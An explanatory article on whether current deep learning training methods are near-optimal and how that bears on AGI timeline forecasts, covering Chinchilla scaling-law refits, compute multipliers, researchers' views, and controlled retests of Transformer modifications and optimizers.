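# Whether current deep learning methods are near-optimal, and what that would mean for AGI timelines

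## Background: compute, scaling laws and algorithmic progress

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems by training neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training consists of repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring its error and changing each parameter slightly to reduce that error. Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 were built this way, and most of them are language models, networks that learned by predicting text.

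AI systems have improved partly because companies use far more computation to train them and partly because researchers have found methods that get more out of that computation. Researchers don't know how much further these methods can improve. Some forecasters suspect that little room remains, which would affect predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions of AGI vary, and forecasts depend partly on which definition is used.

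### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model first works through a large general corpus, predicting each token from the ones before it. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills. One form of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model practise tasks such as mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that attention shifted to reinforcement learning in 2024. Until then, companies had mainly scaled up pretraining and added a little further training.

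The standard score for pretraining is the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.97 is a perplexity of about 7.2, which is roughly as uncertain as an even guess among seven tokens. The loss cannot reach zero, because nobody could predict every word of a text from the words before it.

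Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more, which brings the total to six. The figure usually covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

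The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a leading design for text before the Transformer arrived in 2017. It processes tokens one at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier ones. To process each token, a Transformer draws directly on all earlier tokens, so chips can process a whole passage in parallel. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but sends each token through only a few, so it can have a very large number of parameters with modest computation per token. An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes.

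Comparing such components is hard because their ranking can change during training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared two optimizers, Adam and its variant AdamW. AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through training, but finished notably better. Stopping the runs halfway would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

### Scaling laws

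A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, model size or data grows. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the first influential set for language models. They found that loss fell along smooth power laws, some of which held across more than seven orders of magnitude. With the best use of compute, total loss fell as C^(−0.050), so doubling compute cut it by a little over 3%. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss.

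They also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They concluded that most of any increase should go into model size, with size N growing with compute C as C^0.73. For ten times the compute, that means a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. This answer was superseded when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each.

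Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change and is gradually lowered over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run. Measuring a model partway through a long schedule makes short training look worse than it is, because the learning rate has not yet come down. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

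Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model named Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It outperformed Gopher on nearly every evaluation, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

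The formula behind the prediction, now usually known as the Chinchilla scaling law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that better training can remove.

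How the reducible loss falls with compute takes a few lines of algebra, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out in full. Fix the budget C. Choosing N then settles D, because D = C/(6N). A larger N shrinks the size penalty and raises the data penalty, and the sum is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving this gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best amount of data that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Put those back into the formula and both penalties shrink at the same rate:

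L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The values of α and β therefore determine how much extra compute lowers the loss, and the published values were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The first fit had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding in the printed constants added to the error. Those constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, which is also roughly what the refit gives.

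| | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| γ, the compute exponent | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Fall in reducible loss when compute doubles | 10% | 12% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

The exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues describes total loss, without subtracting the irreducible part, so it is not comparable with γ. In the last row, the compute needed to halve the reducible loss differs by almost a factor of two between two fits to largely the same experiments, so these estimates are imprecise.

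*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but it is not a general rule for good practice. Developers often train a small model on far more data than that because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

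### Compute multipliers and effective compute

One way to measure the value of a better training method is its compute multiplier, which is how many times less training compute it needs to match the old method's result. Amodei uses the term more broadly, for anything that lowers the dollar cost of a given result, including better chips. He puts common improvements at around 1.2, medium ones at around 2 and rare large ones at around 10. Gains that do not overlap multiply, so four separate improvements of 1.2 have about the same effect as one of 2. Judging algorithms requires counting operations instead of dollars, because a faster chip does the same arithmetic for less money.

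On a graph of loss against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the old method's curve slopes down to the right. The new method's curve has the same shape but sits further left. The horizontal gap between the curves at a given loss is the compute multiplier, and the vertical gap at a given amount of compute is the improvement in loss.

Effective compute is training compute times the compute multiplier, which is measured relative to a stated reference method. If the reference method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some loss and a new method needs half that, the new method's multiplier is 2. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method then counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

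Under the scaling law, a compute multiplier of 2 cuts the reducible loss by about 10%, the same as doubling the compute would (2^(−0.155) ≈ 0.90). With the refitted exponent, the cut is nearly 12%.

Putting Gopher's size and data into the refitted formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.182. The best mix of size and data for the same compute gives 0.161, which is 12% lower. So Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the recipe gave a compute multiplier of about 2 at Gopher's scale, without a new architecture. Total loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.98, but small differences in loss can accompany noticeable differences in what a model can do. A small error in measuring loss can also cause a large error in the multiplier.

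The two curves are not always parallel. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes an experiment in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, because the Transformer's curve was steeper. The compute multiplier for a scale-dependent improvement like this means little without the scale at which it was measured.

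Algorithmic progress is improvement in results at fixed training compute, but definitions vary. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page counts better data as well as better algorithms. Estimates also depend on which result is measured, since pretraining loss misses improvements from post-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi interprets the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. That would mean OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of held-out text.

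### Timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, ideally expressed as probabilities over a range of dates. In his essay, Amodei forecasts that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and will require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. More formal forecasts often estimate how much effective compute AGI would take and then project when a developer will have that much.

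Such a projection needs two growth rates, one for training compute and one for the compute multiplier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If, for illustration, better methods triple the compute multiplier each year and AGI requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, then effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches that level in about 2.6 years. If methods stop improving, it takes about 4.3 years.

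Forecasters track growth in compute and algorithmic progress separately because different things can slow them. Compute depends on money, chips and electricity, while algorithmic progress depends on ideas and experiments to test them. On the same dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the compute used in training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year forever. If that growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year and methods did not improve, the thousandfold increase would take seven and a half years. Most estimates of past algorithmic progress are several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.

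### AI systems and training runs in late 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, at 174. They also report that GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, autonomously built attacks that succeeded against six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

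Ordinary office work is still harder for AI models. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (*Our latest work*, November 2026). AI is also speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR credited much of the speed-up to help from AI (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

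As of mid-2026, the largest publicly known training run is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 25 times its estimate of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. Companies disclose little, so larger runs may well exist.

Better models do not always use more compute, though. Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, counting post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this figure. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic said only "most", so the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

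The known training runs are smaller than existing hardware allows. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and expected the Colossus 2 site in Memphis to more than double that by the end of 2026. At that rate, Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in under three weeks. Developers use much of their compute for other purposes, such as experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

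## What "near-optimal" means, and why it pulls forecasts both ways

Current training methods are near-optimal if nobody could find a method that beats them by more than a small factor. Stated this way, the claim is too vague to test, because a method can be close to the best in one respect and far from it in another. To make it testable, we have to specify a goal, a resource, a set of rival methods and the size of the factor.

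### The definition

Write C(M, g) for the training compute that method M needs to reach a result g, such as a given loss on a fixed body of text. M is near-optimal within a factor k if every rival R that anyone could realistically find satisfies

C(M, g) ≤ k × C(R, g)

So no findable rival gets the same result as M with less than 1/k of the compute, which means none has a compute multiplier above k relative to M. The formula can also use data or running cost instead of compute.

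The definition needs the word "findable" because a program that already contained a finished model's parameters would need no training, and every training method would be infinitely wasteful by comparison. But nobody can write that program without first training the model. Whether a method is findable also depends on who is looking and for how long. A large team of AI systems may be able to find some methods that human researchers couldn't find in the next ten years.

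The claim is almost certainly false for a k of 1.01, and a forecaster would learn very little from it for a k of a billion. Under the refitted Chinchilla scaling law, a method with a compute multiplier of 10 cuts the reducible loss by about a third. A factor of 5 equals about a year of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

Whether a method is near-optimal also depends on the scale of training. With k set at 10 and the Transformer as the only alternative, the LSTM is near-optimal at the scale where the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold, but not where it had grown to 26-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how researchers who keep comparing new models with an old reference method can mistake one early improvement for a steady stream of new ones as compute grows. Measured progress can therefore be rapid even if today's methods have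 little room for improvement.

### How the answer depends on the choices

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes compares the original cost of training GPT-2 with the recent cost of matching it. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent project by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the calculations more efficiently on the chips, and 8 from better data.

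The breakdown is a guess, but if it is right, GPT-2's training method was near-optimal within a factor of 10 as long as rivals can change only the learning algorithm, because seven years of work on that found only a factor of 5 in improvements. It was not near-optimal if rivals can also choose better data, which brings the factor to 40.

The same ambiguity affects current methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better data. In that case, learning algorithms could have been close to their limit for years while results at fixed compute kept improving.

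Whether a method is near-optimal also depends on which resource is measured. Chinchilla's mix of model size and data is close to the best use of its training compute. By the refitted formula, a model half the size reaches the same loss with 2.6 times the data. Training the smaller model takes 30% more compute, but running it takes half as much per token. Chinchilla therefore uses at least twice as much compute per token as a model needs to reach that loss.

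A method can likewise be more data-efficient without being more compute-efficient. In the written debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Abram Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a person learns from. Modified Transformers reached about GPT-2's level, partly by going over the text more times, but every extra pass uses more compute. A learner that needs a thousandth of the data but does a thousand times more calculation per token saves no compute, so it would help only developers who were short of data rather than chips.

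The goal matters at least as much. During the apparent lull in OpenAI's pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, someone who looked only at loss could have concluded that its methods had reached their limit, even though post-training was making the models much more capable.

The ceiling is easy to calculate for a few resources. As Byrnes notes, a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity. A training run that uses 40% of that capacity is therefore within a factor of 2.5 of the best possible for that chip and number format. The ceiling for learning algorithms is much harder to work out.

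### The two arguments

Forecasters tend to mention the effect of near-optimality on timelines in passing, without spelling out the reasoning. Reconstructed step by step, the argument that it brings AGI sooner goes like this:

1. Current methods are near-optimal.
2. If nobody could find a much better method, then AGI does not depend on an undiscovered breakthrough.
3. Scaling up a known method takes money, chips and a fairly predictable amount of time, whereas a breakthrough could take decades.
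4. So AGI comes sooner than it would if it required a breakthrough.

The argument that near-optimality delays AGI starts from the same premise:

1. Current methods are near-optimal, so better methods can multiply effective compute by at most k from now on.
2. Effective compute has grown quickly because training compute and methods improved together.
3. Once methods reach their ceiling, effective compute grows only as fast as training compute.
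4. AGI needs more effective compute than anyone has yet.
5. So AGI comes later than it would if methods kept improving.

The two conclusions are compatible because they apply to forecasters with different prior expectations. If current methods are near-optimal, someone who was waiting for a new kind of AI would have a reason to move their forecast earlier, while someone who was extrapolating several-fold algorithmic progress every year would have a reason to move it later.

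*Brains and backprop*, an essay from 2018, is probably the closest published version of the argument for an earlier AGI. It contrasts the hypothesis that human-level AI requires entirely new learning algorithms with the hypothesis that it mostly requires improving current deep learning algorithms and hardware "a lot". Timelines are shorter under the second hypothesis because the first requires both a new idea and the engineering that follows it. But a method that can be improved a lot is not near-optimal. The essay therefore links short timelines to sufficiency, the claim that current methods can reach AGI given more compute and data, rather than to near-optimality.

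The essay also proposes testing whether the brain learns by backpropagation, which deep learning uses to work out how much each parameter contributed to an error. If it does, evolution and human researchers arrived at the same solution, which suggests that deep learning is on the right track. A comment under the essay objects that the missing breakthrough might lie in how a system represents knowledge. Two systems can share a learning rule but represent knowledge differently, so a near-optimal learning rule is weak evidence that the whole system is near-optimal.

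The argument for a later AGI also has weaknesses. It holds only if there is a ceiling on every way of getting more out of a given amount of compute, including better data and post-training, and not just on architectures and optimizers. And if experiments stopped producing better methods, developers could move the compute they now use for experiments into training runs, which would give a one-time boost.

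Where the argument applies, it also limits a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. The loop would stop after a k-fold gain in efficiency, however quickly automated researchers worked. These researchers could still design better chips or help build data centers, but those improvements take longer.

### The missing premise

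The argument for an earlier AGI moves too quickly from "nobody could find a much better method" to "current methods are good enough". Let C\* be the training compute that the best findable method would need to reach AGI. If current methods are near-optimal within a factor k for that goal, they need at most k × C\*. This helps only if somebody can pay for it. The missing premise is

k × C\* ≤ B

where B is the most training compute that any developer could afford by the date in question.

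If k = 10 and C\* is 10^28 FLOP, current methods need at most 10^29, about 200 times the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. Companies have achieved increases of this kind before. If C\* is 10^34, near-optimality guarantees only that 10^35 is enough, which is 200 million times Grok 4's run. Current methods are equally close to optimal in both cases, so knowing that they are near-optimal doesn't tell us the value of C\*. Some forecasters use the human brain to estimate it.

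The inequality also implies that if current methods can't produce AGI with a given amount of compute, then the closer they are to optimal, the more compute AGI must require. Suppose they can't produce it with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. If they are within a factor of 10 of the best findable method, that method needs more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If they are within a factor of 2, it needs more than 2.5 × 10^26. If they were a million times worse, AGI might need very little compute, and the only obstacle would be that nobody had found the method yet. Learning that today's methods are near-optimal should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of C\*, which offsets at least some of the reassurance.

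The factor k also has to hold when the goal is AGI, and evidence about loss might not carry over to that goal. Thane Ruthenis makes the related argument in *A Bear Case* (2025) that scaling laws measure perplexity rather than general intelligence or real-world usefulness.

The factor also has to hold at the scale where AGI becomes possible. The gap between the LSTM and the Transformer grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute between the two measurements. Two measurements can't establish a law, but they show how a rival that looks only slightly better in a small experiment could be far better in a huge training run. Current methods might also need more data than exists, however much compute a developer has.

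Sufficiency does not require near-optimality either. A method that wastes 99.9% of its compute will still reach AGI if the remaining 0.1% is enough.

### Four combinations

Since either claim can be true without the other, there are four possibilities.

| | Someone could find much better methods | Nobody could find much better methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Current methods are sufficient for AGI** | More compute and better methods both bring AGI closer. AI systems that do research could speed things up considerably. | AGI arrives when somebody has enough compute. Money, chips and electricity largely determine the date. |
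| **Current methods are not sufficient for AGI** | AGI waits for a discovery, and the date is hard to predict. Progress could then be sudden, because the new method would start with all the compute that already exists. | AGI stays out of reach until compute becomes much cheaper or more plentiful. |

Whether a method is sufficient depends on the date, because the affordable amount of compute grows. A method that is insufficient in 2027 could be sufficient in 2035 without any change. The bottom right cell also has a small exception, because a modest improvement could still close the gap if current methods need less than k times the affordable compute.

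In both rows, moving from left to right makes AGI later or leaves its date unchanged. If current methods are sufficient, near-optimality removes the algorithmic progress that would have made AGI arrive sooner. If they are insufficient, it removes the hope of a breakthrough. Evidence for near-optimality can therefore make a forecast earlier only if it is also evidence that current methods are sufficient.

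If neuroscientists found that the brain learns in much the same way as current networks and no more efficiently, that would support near-optimality and also show that such methods can produce general intelligence with a known amount of resources. By contrast, a long series of failed attempts to beat the Transformer suggests that improvements are hard to find, but gives little reason to think that a larger Transformer would be an AGI.

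### What research is for if scaling is enough

In the top left cell of the table, AGI would eventually arrive without research, but research is still valuable because it makes AGI cheaper and therefore earlier. In online discussions in 2024, forecasters who expected AGI from scaling alone were asked what AI research is for if more compute is enough. That question rests on the assumption that a sufficient method leaves nothing worth discovering.

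Continuing to scale also requires a lot of research. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and the figure falls to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then work out how to get back to 60%. An outsider would see a larger training run but no algorithmic progress.

Another answer in those discussions was that scaling only has to produce an intermediate system that can do useful AI research. Copies of that system, working in parallel and much faster than people, would then find whatever new methods AGI or superintelligence requires. This argument assumes that current methods are enough to automate research and that large algorithmic gains would still be available afterwards. If current methods are near-optimal, the second assumption is false, and the automated researchers would have little left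 to find.

One participant expected progress to come in a few large jumps, perhaps a single one that would take AI to roughly the best architecture possible. If so, methods could be far from optimal today and near-optimal soon after the next big idea, and a forecaster can't assume that the remaining improvement will arrive gradually.

### Where researchers stand

Much of the public debate is about whether current methods are sufficient for AGI, and participants do not always separate that from whether much better methods exist. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on Transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI. In the words Marcus quotes, Altman only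 predicts a large gain. He evidently doubts that current architectures are near-optimal, but he could still believe that they would eventually lead to AGI.

Altman's colleague Greg Brockman is optimistic that current methods are sufficient for AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI is 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and will have it within a couple of years. The AGI he describes would still have uneven abilities, but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That is an easier target than some sceptics have in mind.

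Researchers at Google DeepMind are less sure. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, thinks existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, but sees about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article on the news site Transformer. In May he said AGI was possible within five years. Also in May, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the company's Gemini models, said that models still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026).

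Others are building companies because they believe current methods are insufficient, though they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun left Meta and is working on world models, which learn from video and other observations to predict the consequences of actions. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants systems to learn entirely from their own experience instead of from human text. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, thinks language models can't invent truly new concepts unless developers combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. Transformer also reports that most leading researchers expect scaling to keep improving models in the near future, and that these alternatives are at an early stage. LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised over $1 billion, which shows that well-informed people take seriously the idea that current methods are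 insufficient, but isn't evidence that the new methods work.

Predictions about specific limits have a mixed record. In early 2025 Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI, and expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 to bring only subtle improvements. But pretraining improved substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. This weakens the case that current methods are insufficient for AGI but doesn't refute it, because a model can improve a great deal and still lack something essential.

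In the debate with Demski, Tsvi gives a more general reason for doubt. He argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that humans have found few of them so far. Demski replies that AI companies have already changed course when a method ran into its limits, adding training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and that they can keep trying after a failure. Both think current methods leave a lot of room for improvement, but they disagree about how long it will take people, or AI systems, to find what is missing.

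Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will typically last about T more. In one common form of the law, the chance of lasting another t years is T/(T + t), which leaves a 25% chance of ending within T/3 years. The Transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years.

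Alexander adds that companies have little reason to take risks on new paradigms while scaling works, and that they already have plenty of proposals to try if it stops working. The rule is crude, though, because it estimates when the next major advance will come, and that advance might not be the one AGI needs.

Byrnes describes an older disagreement that is closer to the question of near-optimality itself. One side, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people working on a machine learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. The other holds that many improvements always remain, which take thousands of person-years to find and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first view. He estimates that since 2018 better learning algorithms have added less than a factor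 of ten to what the Transformer achieved. He also stresses that he has no experience of training language models and that their history is only weak evidence about other kinds of AI.

Byrnes nevertheless expects a completely different paradigm, one that needs very little compute, to replace language models. The two views are consistent because the school he favours makes an exception for paradigm shifts. Current methods can be close to the limit of their own paradigm and still be far worse than another. Together, his views also imply that the step from the next paradigm's first promising results to superintelligence could be very short, because if researchers always reach the ceiling of a new approach quickly, they would do so again.

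## Do published improvements survive controlled tests at larger scale?

Researchers regularly publish methods that appear to halve the compute needed to train a language model, but when several research groups retested published improvements under equal conditions, most of the gains shrank or disappeared. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues list ten recent optimizers whose inventors reported speed-ups over AdamW, long the standard choice. For nine of the ten, the reported speed-up was at least twofold. If such gains were real and held in large training runs, current methods would be far from optimal.

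### The 2021 test

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters, and each modified version roughly matched it in either parameters or computation. The team trained every model on the same text with the same settings and compared how well the models predicted unseen text. They then trained the models further on specific tasks, such as answering questions and summarising articles, and compared them again.

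Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. SwiGLU and GeGLU, gated versions of the simple nonlinear function inside each layer, were among the exceptions and improved results without slowing the model. RMSNorm, which uses less computation to keep the signals inside the network at a steady size, improved results and made training faster. Mixture-of-experts models also did better with roughly the same computation. Other changes helped but had drawbacks, such as a new way of computing the output probabilities that made the model almost 40% slower.

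Several of the successful ideas, including the mixture of experts, came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test. They suspected that many improvements depend on details of the surrounding code. Errors in their own versions of the techniques are a less likely explanation, because they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also raised the possibility that the original Transformer was nearly perfect.

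### A larger test in 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with a newer set of ideas, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared a baseline with 19 modified versions, each with about 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, with the same optimizer settings and almost exactly the same computation per step. That is about 19 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio. One run took roughly 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about one three-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4.

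They judged the models by their average accuracy on 12 downstream tests, which measure what a finished model can do, such as answering science questions, instead of how well it predicts text. Two runs of the same model get slightly different scores because training starts from random numbers. To measure this noise, the team trained the baseline with three random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. They then expressed each result as a multiple of that noise:

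z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208

The best modification, Softpick, scored 49.22%, a gain of 0.93 points (z of about 4.5). By the usual threshold of |z| > 2, six modifications helped, six hurt and seven made no clear difference.

But the usual threshold lets through about one useless change in 20. If all 19 modifications were useless, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so a result counts only if chance would produce such a large difference with a probability below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. HybridNorm passed, with a probability of 0.0014. For QK-Norm it was 0.012, which is low enough for a single test but not for 19. Softpick and HybridNorm were the only improvements that survived the correction, and five of the harmful results also survived it.

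| Modification | What it changes | Points gained or lost at 1.2 billion | Survives correction | Points gained or lost at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Ignores tokens that would get less than an equal share of attention | +0.9 | Yes | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Moves one normalisation step in each layer | +0.7 | Yes | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.5 | No | +1.4 |
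| Sandwich Norm | Adds a second normalisation step | +0.5 | No | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | Uses a simpler nonlinear function | +0.5 | No | +0.9 |
| Selective Attention | Lowers the weight of distracting tokens | +0.4 | No | +1.1 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Combines two changes | +0.3 | No | +1.7 |
| Hyper-connections (simplified) | Adds a second signal path between layers | −2.0 | Yes, as harmful | Training failed |
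| Sigmoid Attention | Weights each token independently of the others | −16.1 | Yes, as harmful | −18.0 |

Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 of the configurations at 3 billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm failed on all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Two other modifications also failed to train. The seven promising ones that finished all beat the baseline again, but Softpick dropped from first to sixth, and the ranking at 1.2 billion parameters did not predict the ranking at 3 billion.

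Softpick was therefore the only modification to pass both the correction and the larger test. The statistical evidence for it is weaker than its z-score suggests, because the formula treats a rough noise estimate from three runs as exact. The team also trained Softpick with three seeds, and a comparison that allows for uncertainty in both sets of runs gives a probability of 0.0053, which is too high to meet the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

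However, the larger runs suggest that some of the other small gains are real. The seven modifications gained 1.2 points on average at 3 billion parameters, compared with 0.5 at 1.2 billion. The larger baseline ran only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they are. But if the noise was similar to the smaller model's, that would have taken a very unlucky run.

A gain of 0.93 points may also be equivalent to a sizable compute multiplier. The baseline's score rose by 1.6 points when the model grew from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, which took roughly 2.5 times the compute. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a 0.93-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.7. The true multiplier is probably lower, because enlarging a model without training it on more text is an inefficient way to use compute.

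Using downstream tests also made a difference. Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, so comparing losses alone would have made it look nearly as good, but its downstream accuracy was 16 points lower.

### Optimizers

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, based on the size of its recent gradients, which measure how changing the parameter would affect the error. Muon and SOAP instead treat each layer's parameters as a matrix. Muon factors the running average of the gradients into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of the change in each direction, and replaces it with UVᵀ. This makes the changes equally strong in all directions, so a few directions don't dominate. SOAP rotates the gradients into coordinates where they are nearly uncorrelated and applies Adam there.

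Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they extrapolated the best settings from smaller ones. They defined speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, divided by the number that optimizer used.

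Many earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a speed-up as large as those claimed for most new optimizers. None of the other optimizers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. For Muon and SOAP, the speed-up fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and Muon did no better than AdamW on downstream tests. A scaling law fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

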